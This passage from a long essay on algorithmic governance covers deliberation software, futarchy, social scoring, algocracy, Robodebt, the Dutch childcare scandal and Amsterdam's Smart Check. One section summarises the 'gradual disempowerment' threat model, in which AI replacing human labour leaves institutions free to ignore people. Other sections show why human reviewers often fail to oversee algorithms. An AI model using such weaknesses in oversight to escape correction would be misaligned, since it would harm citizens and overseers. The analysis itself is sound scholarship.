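3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner.
4. The members criticise the winning draft, and the software repeats the process with their criticisms included.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points after the process. The revised statements gave minority critics more weight than their share of the group. The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine beats a skilled mediator. The machine ran on Chinchilla, a model from 2022, and a current model would probably write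 better drafts.

The software looks for a statement that people will endorse, and endorsement is again a proxy for what a public body would want. A vague statement can win endorsement by avoiding the point in dispute. The machine also does not check facts, so a group could unite around a false claim. These risks are tolerable when the result of the discussion goes to people who still have to decide, but they would be serious if a ministry treated the winning statement as the decision.

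### Betting on policy

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed letting a market decide which policies a government adopts. Under his system, which he calls futarchy, citizens would elect representatives to define a measure of national welfare. Speculators would then bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure, and the government would have to adopt a policy if market prices implied that welfare would be higher with it than without it.

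Suppose a city measures welfare on an index from 0 to 100 and is considering a congestion charge. Traders can buy one contract that pays the later value of the index in euros if the charge goes ahead, and another that pays that value if it does not. The organisers cancel and refund all trades in the contract whose condition is not met. If the first contract trades at 62 and the second at 58, traders collectively expect the index to be 4 points higher with the charge, so the city introduces it. Traders can profit from useful information but lose money if they bet on wishful thinking.

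The main objection is that these prices reflect what will probably accompany a policy, which may differ from what the policy will cause. For example, a city might be considering a stadium that would lower the index by 2 points. Without the stadium, the index will be 70 if the economy does well and 50 if it does badly. Traders do not yet know which will happen, but they expect the city to build only if the economy does well. The contract for building is then worth 68 and the contract for not building 50. The 18-point gap makes the stadium look beneficial, although it would do harm. This can happen whenever the decision depends on something traders do not yet know.

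A city could avoid the problem by deciding a small share of proposals by lottery and paying out only on bets about those proposals, because the lottery's results don't depend on the economy. But it would sometimes have to adopt a policy that everyone expected to fail. Even with a perfect market, the city would choose policies for their effect on the index, and these might not serve the goal the index stands for.

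Cryptocurrency projects have run the real trials. MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain, has used conditional markets since late 2023 to decide on its members' proposals, with the price of its own token as the measure of success. In 2025 Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, let a market choose five projects for grants and compared them with its usual committee's choices. The market's choices attracted more deposits overall, but its forecasts were far too high. Traders used play money, which gave them less reason to be careful, and one round with so few projects is weak evidence of which method chooses better. Token holders can also agree on a goal unusually easily because they all want the price to rise, whereas citizens share no such measure.

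### What the successes have in common

The designs that work each do one small job. Deferred acceptance assigns places, and Community Notes determines whether a few lines of text appear under a post. A narrow job limits what participants and the system can do to each other, so designers can prove something about the rules or at least test them. Nobody could run the same kind of test on a system that adjusted benefits, fines and school places together to raise general well-being.

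They also start from a goal that most participants already accept. Boston's families disagreed about which schools were good, but few would have defended a procedure that punished honest answers. Where people disagree about the goal itself, none of these systems settles the disagreement. Polis and the Habermas Machine can show how far people agree, and futarchy leaves the argument to politicians.

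Known rules also matter in practice, because families can follow the advice to rank schools honestly only if they have reason to believe it. Outside researchers could discover the second line of disagreement in Community Notes because X publishes its code and ratings. Publication alone is not enough, since it took specialists to notice that Boston's walking-distance rule had almost no effect. Publishing the formula is safer for deferred acceptance than for a score that firms can raise through paperwork, because pupils gain nothing by trying to exploit it.

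Most of the learning systems here have little direct power. A post stays online even if the note attached to it is wrong, and a county can ignore a popular statement. School assignment is binding, but its rule stays fixed while families choose. There is much less evidence for systems that both learn from people and decide what they receive.

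## Could people refuse it, and who would hold power through it?

A volunteer can leave Community Notes at any time and lose very little, but someone who freely joins a scheme that employers, banks and the town hall also rely on can lose a great deal by leaving. Cristianini and Scantamburlo use the term "gravitational pull" for the way staying out of a system becomes a greater disadvantage as more people join. They doubt that a European government would openly set up algorithmic regulation of a whole society, but think it could still emerge as smaller schemes grow and merge. They see two likely starting points in a national identity system, which can connect records from many sources, and a score for a single profession, which can spread to others.

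### From optional to unavoidable

Cristianini and Scantamburlo give an example from their own profession. An ORCID number identifies a researcher, so that databases do not confuse two people with the same name. The service encourages researchers to link the number to other services, including citation indices, and many journals accept papers only from authors who have one. If a score for academics were attached to the number, anyone who wanted to publish in those journals would have to accept the score too. The score is hypothetical, and Cristianini and Scantamburlo see nothing sinister in ORCID. But because each step makes sense by itself, researchers could all end up being scored without anyone having proposed it.

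In 2010 the Indian government began issuing Aadhaar, a 12-digit identity number linked to a person's fingerprints and iris scans, and described enrolment as voluntary. The Supreme Court ordered in 2013 that nobody should suffer for lacking a number. By 2016 more than a billion people had one, and the government soon told people to link it to their tax returns, bank accounts and mobile phones. In 2018 the court struck down the requirements for bank accounts and phones but upheld those for income tax and welfare benefits. Aadhaar doesn't score people, but most Indian taxpayers and welfare claimants now need it.

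Estonia's parliament made the national identity card compulsory before the state issued any. This was initially more coercive than India's approach, but opponents knew what they were opposing and when to oppose it. A voluntary scheme that gradually becomes necessary may never face a decisive vote, though the Indian ruling shows that a court can still reverse part of the process.

### A model of joining

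A simple invented model shows when a scheme grows until nobody can afford to refuse it. Joining costs each person something, such as privacy or time, and these costs are spread evenly across the population from 0 to 1. Staying out costs *k* times the share of people already in. In each round, everyone whose cost of joining is no higher than the cost of staying out belongs to the scheme, and everyone else stays out or leaves. Hence

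new share = *k* × old share,

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose a tenth of the population starts in the scheme.

| Round | Share in the scheme, *k* = 1.5 | Share in the scheme, *k* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 8% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 33.8% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 50.6% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| 6 | 100% | 2.6% |

The scheme grows from even a small group of early members to include everyone if *k* is above 1, and dies out if *k* is below 1. Once everyone has joined with *k* = 1.5, staying out costs 1.5, which is more than joining costs anyone. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by being the only one to leave.

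Full membership does not show that people approve of the scheme. They may belong only to avoid penalties, such as landlords turning away anyone without a score. In that case, membership gives them nothing they lacked before the scheme existed, and they still bear an average joining cost of 0.5. Nearly everyone would be better off if the scheme did not exist, but while it does, each person does better by staying in than by leaving.

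A guaranteed offline alternative works by lowering *k*. Suppose 0.7 of the 1.5 comes from offices that close their counters and withdraw paper forms as the scheme grows. If the law guarantees an equally good service offline, that part disappears and *k* falls to 0.8. A worse alternative, with long queues and short opening hours, might remove only 0.4, leaving *k* at 1.1. Everyone would still join, but it would take 25 rounds instead of six.

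A useful scheme can survive the guarantee. In the basic model, membership matters only because other people have joined. If the scheme also gives each member a fixed benefit of 0.1, perhaps by saving time on forms, then with *k* = 0.8 membership settles at half the population, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The half who mind the scheme least use it, and the rest use the counter. The public body has to pay for both, which is the main argument against the guarantee.

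The model also assumes that people can leave as easily as they joined. But an organisation may keep the records of people who leave, and reopening a closed service counter costs more than keeping one open, so a guarantee that people can leave works best if it comes early.

### Ways of influencing people

In 2018, Christopher Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman classified the ways software can influence a person whose choices it depends on. The main forms are coercion, deception and persuasion, and persuasion includes trading and nudging. The public examples in the table are invented.

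| Form | What the software does | Online example | Public example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Removes options or sets conditions for access | A site makes people watch an advertisement first | A benefits portal rejects anyone who will not share their location |
| Deception | Misrepresents an option | A headline promises something the article lacks | A message calls a voluntary interview compulsory |
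| Trading | Offers something that benefits both sides | A site offers relevant videos and gains viewing time | A city pays drivers to leave the car at home |
| Nudging | Uses people's habits and biases, without changing what they gain or lose | A site selects an option in advance | A licensing service selects automatic renewal in advance |

A trade can become coercion as a system becomes harder to avoid. A discount in exchange for personal data is a trade if the customer can easily shop elsewhere. If every shop, landlord and employer wants the same data, people can no longer realistically refuse, even if the wording of the offer hasn't changed. Burr and colleagues discuss a German competition case about whether Facebook's popularity left people free to reject its data terms. In 2019 the German competition authority decided that they had no real choice, because the only alternative was to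 go without the network.

Nudging can support a person's autonomy as well as undermine it. Someone who wants to exercise but keeps putting it off may welcome a well-timed reminder from a fitness tracker. The risk is greater when software finds its own nudges by trial and error, because it learns from clicks, which are a poor guide to what people value. Cristianini (2020) warns in *AI and human autonomy* that this feedback can steer people away from what benefits them and towards compulsive behaviour.

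He suggests negative feedback might help. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when one recommended video makes a person want another. Negative feedback brings a system back to rest, as when a search engine answers a question and the person stops searching. A public service could likewise aim to solve people's problems so they don't need to return. But if it measured success only by how few people came back, discouraging people from returning would also count as success.

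It is less certain whether these systems change people's beliefs and habits in the long run. Burr and colleagues' framework identifies ways this could happen but does not measure how often it does. The experiments with social media feeds had small effects on people's feelings about politics.

### Do scores replace moral judgement?

Cristianini and Scantamburlo raise another objection, which would apply even if every incentive were honest and easy to refuse. Suppose a man visits an elderly neighbour because he worries about her, and the city starts giving points for such visits. He now has two reasons to go, and the points are easier to count. He may start to prefer the visits that earn most, and think less about whether she wants company. Good habits depend partly on judging which habits are good, and a system that constantly adjusts people's behaviour may give them less practice at judging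 this for themselves.

The objection also applies to a system that successfully promotes the common good. If people help one another only for the reward, they may do the right things without feeling that they owe one another anything. People can also start to judge one another by their scores. Cristianini and Scantamburlo cite a report that some Chinese dating sites encouraged users to display their Sesame Credit scores, treating being good with money as a sign of a good partner.

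There is some evidence that incentives can weaken a sense of obligation. In a study published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had some day-care centres in Haifa start fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had come to see lateness as something they could buy. The study covered only ten centres and a small fine, so it isn't a basis for predicting how a whole society would respond to scores. It does show that withdrawing an incentive may not restore the earlier attitude.

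One reply is that governments already steer people with laws and taxes. A tobacco tax gives smokers a selfish reason to stop, and few people think it destroys their character. Many drivers obey the speed limit partly because they fear a fine, but they can still care about pedestrians. Anyone who objected to every incentive would have to object to much of what governments do.

This reply works for narrow schemes. The invented reward for leaving the car at home resembles a tax because it applies to one kind of act and leaves a person's other choices alone. The reply works less well for a general score, which combines many kinds of conduct into a judgement of the person and can affect anything from a loan application to a job interview. Smokers can pay tobacco tax and still think it unfair, but people with a low score can't easily stop others from treating it as a fact about their character.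 European Union law already bans some forms of social scoring.

### The power to set the goal

Someone has to run the infrastructure that collects the data and calculates the scores or rewards in these systems, and whoever sets the rules for that calculation can steer the whole group. The systems can look decentralised because millions of people make their own choices without being given orders, but Cristianini and Scantamburlo argue that this freedom may be partly an illusion.

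In the traffic scheme, for example, if an official lowers the city's target from 80,000 peak trips to 60,000, the software will raise the reward from 10 euros to 20, and drivers will give up another 20,000 trips. Each driver still decides freely whether to drive, but none of them voted for the change, and some may not know it happened. The official also sees data on every trip, while each driver sees only the current reward.

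Many such decisions look too technical to attract attention. For example, Freadom's staff set a numerical value for opening a story's description. In a system that allocated public services, a contractor voters have never heard of could choose a number like that.

In *The Human in the Machine*, Yasseri (2025) finds a similar imbalance in the workplace, where software enforces rules that people used to negotiate. A worker could try to persuade a supervisor that a target was unreasonable, but cannot argue with the software.

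However, whoever sets a goal does not fully control the result, because people adapt and the proxies used to measure progress can fail. Legislatures also set goals for millions of people, and few people consider that illegitimate in itself. Hidden power is therefore less of a concern when an elected body sets the target openly and can change it than when an agency or company can change it without telling anyone.

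### Algocracy

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, examines what happens to democratic legitimacy when public decisions depend on algorithms. He uses "algocracy" as a neutral term for a system of government in which algorithms organise the data behind decisions and shape how people can take part in them. The term does not mean that a computer has seized power. Prices structure what people do in a market, laws and regulations do so in a bureaucracy, and algorithms do so in an algocracy, often inside an existing bureaucracy.

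He distinguishes hiddenness, when organisations collect and use people's data without their knowledge or consent, from opacity, when people cannot understand the reasoning behind a decision even if they know exactly what data went into it. He considers opacity at least as serious a concern.

His argument adapts one that the philosopher David Estlund made about rule by the wise, or epistocracy:

1. Public decisions have better and worse outcomes, and the quality of the outcomes affects whether a way of making decisions is legitimate.
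2. Some people are better than others at identifying the good outcomes.
3. Decisions are therefore more likely to be legitimate if those people make them.

Danaher applies the idea of rule by the wise to algorithms. If software predicts tax fraud better than officials do, it seems that it should be given more authority for the sake of good outcomes. But he thinks legitimacy also depends on procedure, including whether the people affected can understand a decision and contribute to it. Better software could therefore improve outcomes while leaving people less involved in the decisions.

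He considers two responses and is pessimistic about both. He thinks resisting such systems would be morally undesirable because it would mean giving up real benefits. He also thinks it would be hard to accommodate them satisfactorily by preserving meaningful human participation alongside the algorithms.

Estlund himself rejected the third step, because knowing better than other people does not give someone the right to rule them. His objection applies equally to software, so it weakens the case for giving algorithms authority. Governments may still adopt them because they are cheap and accurate, and people would then face the same loss of understanding.

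The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2018 that people often demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers, whose real reasons can also be hard to discover. This is a good reply to anyone who compares software with a perfectly transparent official. But a government can use one opaque model to decide every case in a country, whereas an opaque official handles a limited number of cases and may disagree with colleagues.

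### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is concerned more with whether institutions still need people than with whether people understand them. It argues that governments, economies and cultures serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and carry out orders.

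If AI did most of this work, the second reason would weaken. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less need for healthy, educated and cooperative citizens. One with automated police would have less to fear from officers who refused an order. People might still vote, but a government would lose less by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens.

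Kulveit and colleagues also expect the losses to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more replacement. The obvious remedies could create new problems. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would replace lost wages, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. None of this requires an AI system to seek power or disobey its designers. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose its influence and possibly go extinct, and that nobody has a convincing plan to prevent this.

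*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions accounts of gradual disempowerment, arguing that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. The assumption matters because a state that automated half its offices would still need workers and taxpayers, and so would still have reason to listen to them. The case for gradual disempowerment is strongest if AI can eventually replace people in nearly every role.

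The comparison with oil states is also open to dispute. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, although it also collects high taxes. In a 2011 study, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for reliance on oil and minerals to make them more authoritarian. Other researchers have found such an effect in the period since about 1980. The comparison makes the mechanism plausible, but it can't establish how a state would behave if it hardly needed people.

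The two arguments call for different remedies. Explaining every decision clearly would largely answer Danaher's concern about opacity, but would do little for citizens whose government no longer needed their cooperation. Conversely, a government could depend heavily on its citizens' work and taxes while making decisions that none of them understood.

An autonomous social machine by definition depends on its participants, which gives them some power as a group. Ride-hailing drivers, for example, can log off together to raise their pay. Kulveit and colleagues describe how that power could disappear. If driverless cars can do the work, the company can ignore such a protest.

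## Can officials overrule it, and who answers for its errors?

Officials can usually overturn a single decision if they notice it is wrong, but correcting the system that produced it is much harder. With an autonomous social machine, it can also be hard to say who was at fault, because the behaviour comes from the software and its users together, and each may have acted reasonably.

### Who knew what?

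The hypothetical licensing agent discussed earlier learned from past applications to ask restaurants for extra documents. In this version of the example, a supplier designed the agent and a contractor runs it for the city. A café owner gives up after the fifth request for documents and loses the premises she had reserved.

| | What they knew | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | How the agent learns, but not what it would learn in this city | The learning method and the list of documents the agent may request |
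| Operator | Daily figures, such as the share of applications with errors | The settings, and whether the agent ran that day |
| City | The goal it had set, and any complaints it received | The goal, the contract and the licensing rules |
| Applicants | Their own applications | How they filled in the form |

Other restaurant owners helped cause the harm, because the agent learned from their careless forms to treat restaurants as untrustworthy. But it would be absurd to blame them, since they did not know their forms were training anything.

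The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they can predict and control what it does. If the machine keeps changing its own rules, its maker and operator may be unable to do either, and Matthias thought it would then be unfair to blame them. His argument is stronger for a social machine, whose behaviour also depends on thousands of people who take no instructions from the maker or operator.

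One reply is that the city chose to put an unpredictable system in charge of licences and could have switched it off. The law often makes people pay for harm they did not foresee. In many countries, the keeper of a dangerous animal is liable if it bites someone, and employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit at work. A court could likewise hold the city liable without working out which applicant or line of code contributed most to the harm. The city could then try to recover the money from its supplier.

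This would get the café owner her compensation, which is probably what she needs most, but it would do less to settle who deserves blame. If the city pays out of taxes, the people who made the bad choice may lose nothing. She would also have to show that the agent caused her loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed making this easier to prove in claims about AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules cover software, but they deal with injury, damaged property and lost data, not delayed licences.

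### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how long a government can leave even a simple error uncorrected. It was meant to recover welfare benefits the government thought it had overpaid. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it equally among the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency asked the person to prove that the reported income was right, and it demanded money from anyone who did not.

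Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. Her average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight she was on benefits. Under an invented rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, she would appear to owe A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in all, although she owes nothing.

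Officials had averaged incomes before, as a last resort. The practical difference when software did it by default was that no official had to decide whether an average made sense for the person concerned. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that some of the scheme's developers honestly saw no difference in principle.

A Senate committee report, *Accountability and justice*, estimated that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

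In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the Law Society Journal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in early 2017 and concluded that it followed the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled that investigation. The scheme resumed after the Ombudsman's report and continued until November 2019.

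The public paid for most of this. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, but A$1.76 billion of that is cancelled and refunded debts that the government should never have claimed, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*. Compensation comes to about A$587 million, made up of A$112 million from a first settlement in 2021 and A$475 million from a second, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026. About 125,000 people registered for the second settlement, so they will receive at most A$3,800 each on average. Payments for individually assessed claims should start in mid-2028, two years after the approval, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

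Individual blame was much harder to establish. The settlement contains no admission of liability (Federal Court of Australia, *Notice of Proposed Settlement*, 2025). The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but it referred neither for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal court. It cleared the minister who took the scheme to Cabinet. The scheme was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission, and he had relied on his department's assurance that it needed no new legislation. A responsibility gap can therefore arise in an ordinary bureaucracy, even without software that learns.

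### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office also pays childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a model that gave each application a risk score, and officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that officials could not see why an application had scored highly. The office also stopped benefits for groups of parents because it suspected their childminding agency of fraud.

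The tax office could reclaim an entire childcare benefit over a small error. For example, a parent who had paid only 1,800 euros of a required 2,000-euro contribution to childcare costs might have to repay the whole benefit, perhaps 8,000 euros. Officials thought the law required this, and the highest administrative court agreed until October 2019. But in 2017 one of the office's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised it to compensate parents in one of the fraud investigations, and the national ombudsman criticised its treatment of 232 families in the same case. The office did not follow Palmen's advice.

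The government has since recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least 30,000 euros. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and stayed in office. The data protection authority fined the tax office 2.75 million euros for unlawfully using nationality data, but the money stayed within the state.

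Neither Robodebt nor the Dutch model was an autonomous social machine. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the royal commission found Robodebt's coded rules stayed in place until people changed them. The Dutch model learned from past applications, but it only selected cases for officials to check. The ruinous demands resulted from how officials and judges interpreted the law.

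Both failures were therefore easier to trace than those of a social machine would be. Anyone with a year of payslips could find Robodebt's error, and the same error affected everyone whose income varied. The licensing agent's rule may have changed several times since the café owner applied, and its requests to her depended partly on other people's forms, so an investigator who resubmitted her application today might get a different result. Officials ignored a plain arithmetical mistake for years, and they could more easily dismiss complaints about a system whose mistakes nobody can reproduce.

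### Do human reviewers catch errors?

Many laws and policies address this danger by requiring a person to review what software recommends. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the Platform Work Directive requires a person to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight they require. He also thinks the policies can make matters worse, because the promise of oversight makes a flawed algorithm look safe and lets an agency avoid responsibility for adopting it.

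Recent experiments support his first conclusion. In a 2025 study, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. With no AI or a neutral one, participants chose equally qualified white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the AI strongly favoured one race, they followed it about 90 per cent of the time. The participants were online volunteers with no stake in the jobs, so real recruiters might be more careful.

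In a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. In interviews, professionals said they put their company's interests before fairness, so better training in spotting bias might not be enough.

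Reviewers do better when they have information the software lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline used a risk score to decide which reports to investigate, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they could not see the error. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records. Participants in the hiring experiment had little information beyond a résumé and the AI's recommendation.

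Workload also affects whether officials overrule software. When Polish employment offices used software to sort jobseekers into three categories, the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, found that clerks changed the result in fewer than one case in 100. The clerks may have been careless, or the software may have been right most of the time. An agency could find out by adding deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

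Even an excellent reviewer could miss the licensing agent's problem, because each request for a document may look sensible by itself. The problem appears only when someone compares groups and sees that the agent sends restaurants four requests per application but sends shops one. Oversight of a social machine therefore has to include regular checks of the whole system as well as single cases.

### The right to contest a decision

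People affected by a decision have the strongest reason to look for mistakes in it. Article 22 of the GDPR gives them a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

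An organisation could try to get around the word "solely" by having a person give final approval. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, the German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank could say it did not know how the agency had reached the score, and the agency could say it had not made the decision.

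The same reasoning could apply to an employment office whose staff nearly always follow a supplier's score. But a claimant would have to show how heavily staff relied on the score, which is difficult unless the office records how often they depart from it.

In February 2025 the court ruled on how much an organisation has to explain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the protection of those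 secrets against the customer's right to an explanation.

The café owner could learn from this kind of explanation, for example, that a shop with identical papers would have got its licence after one request. But the city can give her an accurate answer only if it has kept the version of the agent that handled her application.

Article 22 also does not cover harm that builds up gradually. When a learning platform sets a pupil one slightly easier exercise, the effect is not serious. After a year of such exercises she may be well behind her classmates, yet no single choice was important enough to challenge.

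### Stopping the whole system

Winning a challenge may change nothing for anyone else. AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018) notes that people who persisted through two internal reviews and then a tribunal generally got their Robodebt cases corrected. But the tribunal held its first-level hearings in private and did not publish the decisions. Terry Carney, a tribunal member who ruled against the scheme in 2017, wrote for the University of Sydney (2023) that the government appealed none of the 220 rulings against it because an appeal would have made them public. A minister in the next government put the number of adverse rulings at 424, in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Even the higher figure equals only about one for every thousand people affected, so the agency could lose all those cases and continue the scheme.

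Some officials did not know what the tribunal had said. The New Daily (2023) reported that a manager in charge of appeals told the royal commission she had not read the key ruling of 2017. She said her branch of 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year. An agency needs someone to look for rulings that apply to other cases. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for bringing such rulings to senior officials and publishing the important ones. It also recommended giving front-line staff better ways to report problems, and stopping recovery while a person disputes a debt, unless the law expressly allows recovery to continue.

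Once officials accept that a system is faulty, they may not need to switch all of it off.

| Action | What continues | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the learning | Decisions under the current rule | Software that can run without updating itself |
| Suspend penalties | Payments, advice and reminders | Penalties that staff can turn off separately |
| Return to a fixed rule | Automatic decisions that people can check | A written rule that staff have kept up to date |
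| Switch everything off | Work done by hand | Trained staff, paper forms and open counters |

Freezing the learning stops the rule from getting worse but leaves a bad rule in force. Suspending penalties is often the best emergency measure because the office can collect a valid debt a few months late but cannot easily repair the damage to someone who has lost a home.

An office can switch everything off only if it has enough people to do the work. Suppose its software decides 1,000 claims a day and a caseworker can decide 20, so replacing the software would take 50 caseworkers. If the office has kept only ten, they can decide 200 claims a day and the backlog grows by 800 a day. After 20 working days, 16,000 people are waiting. If the office then finds another 50 caseworkers, it can decide 1,200 claims a day, but clearing the backlog will take another 80 working days. A manager who expects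 this has a strong reason to leave a faulty system running, even if the law requires human control. Switching it off would be an easier decision if the office kept a small team in practice at deciding claims and continued to pay existing claimants at their last correct rate.

The office also needs records that let it find everyone the fault affected. For each decision, it should keep the data used, the software version, the goal and settings in force, and any change a reviewer made. Australia was able to identify the debts that relied on averaging and cancel them all. If a system updates every night, the office may have to rerun hundreds of old versions to find the people each one treated wrongly.

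Restoring an earlier version may not undo changes in people's behaviour, as the experiment with X's feed showed. Other organisations may also depend on the system. If banks and landlords use a public score, the agency that runs it has to tell them to stop using it and to correct the decisions they have already based on it.

Someone must also have the authority to stop the system. In the Robodebt case, the National Anti-Corruption Commission blamed a rushed timetable and unreasonable pressure on staff to deliver the scheme, despite concerns that warranted independent legal advice. A public body would do better to give this authority to an official whose career does not depend on the savings expected from the system, and to let that official see the complaints, tribunal rulings and raw data without going through the team that runs the system.

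## What must be in place before deployment?

Cristianini and Scantamburlo wrote in 2019 that everyone involved should debate algorithmic regulation publicly before anyone deploys it. Such a system transfers power from existing institutions to new ones, and they warned that the transfer might be hard to reverse.

In *The Shortcut* (2023), Cristianini later called auditability the most fundamental property to expect of an intelligent agent. This technical requirement means that designers have built the agent so that people can inspect it. Safety, fairness, privacy and transparency depend on auditability, because people cannot verify them in a system they cannot inspect. The debate is still necessary, because an auditor could confirm that the hypothetical traffic scheme keeps peak trips near 80,000 but not that 80,000 was the right target.

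Nello Cristianini told AIhub that researchers should establish the effects of delegating decisions to machines before lawmakers try to regulate them (*Interview with Nello Cristianini*, 2023). Some of those effects appear only when real people use a system, so a public body has to run a trial to find them. Amsterdam did this with an algorithm for screening welfare applications.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

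When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among them and save 2.4 million euros a year.

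The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged any that scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can stand in for ethnicity. They also chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each fact adds to a score. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

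The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and early 2022, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* breaks down the original model's results by nationality. A "sound" application here is one that did not need investigating.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
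|---|---|---|
| Share of all applications flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applications that were sound but flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of sound applications flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applications that were sound | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often mistaken. No adjustment could simply equalise every row. The second row is the first multiplied by the last, so a model that equalised the second and last rows would have to flag both groups at the same rate, even if one group's applications contained more errors.

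The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row, to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It retrained the model, giving more weight to faulty applications from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. For sound applications, it did the reverse. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. But the gap in the last measure grew, and so did a gap the city had not examined, between full-time parents and other applicants.

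Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers, which few public bodies do before replacing them with software. They too made more mistakes about some groups than others, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants.

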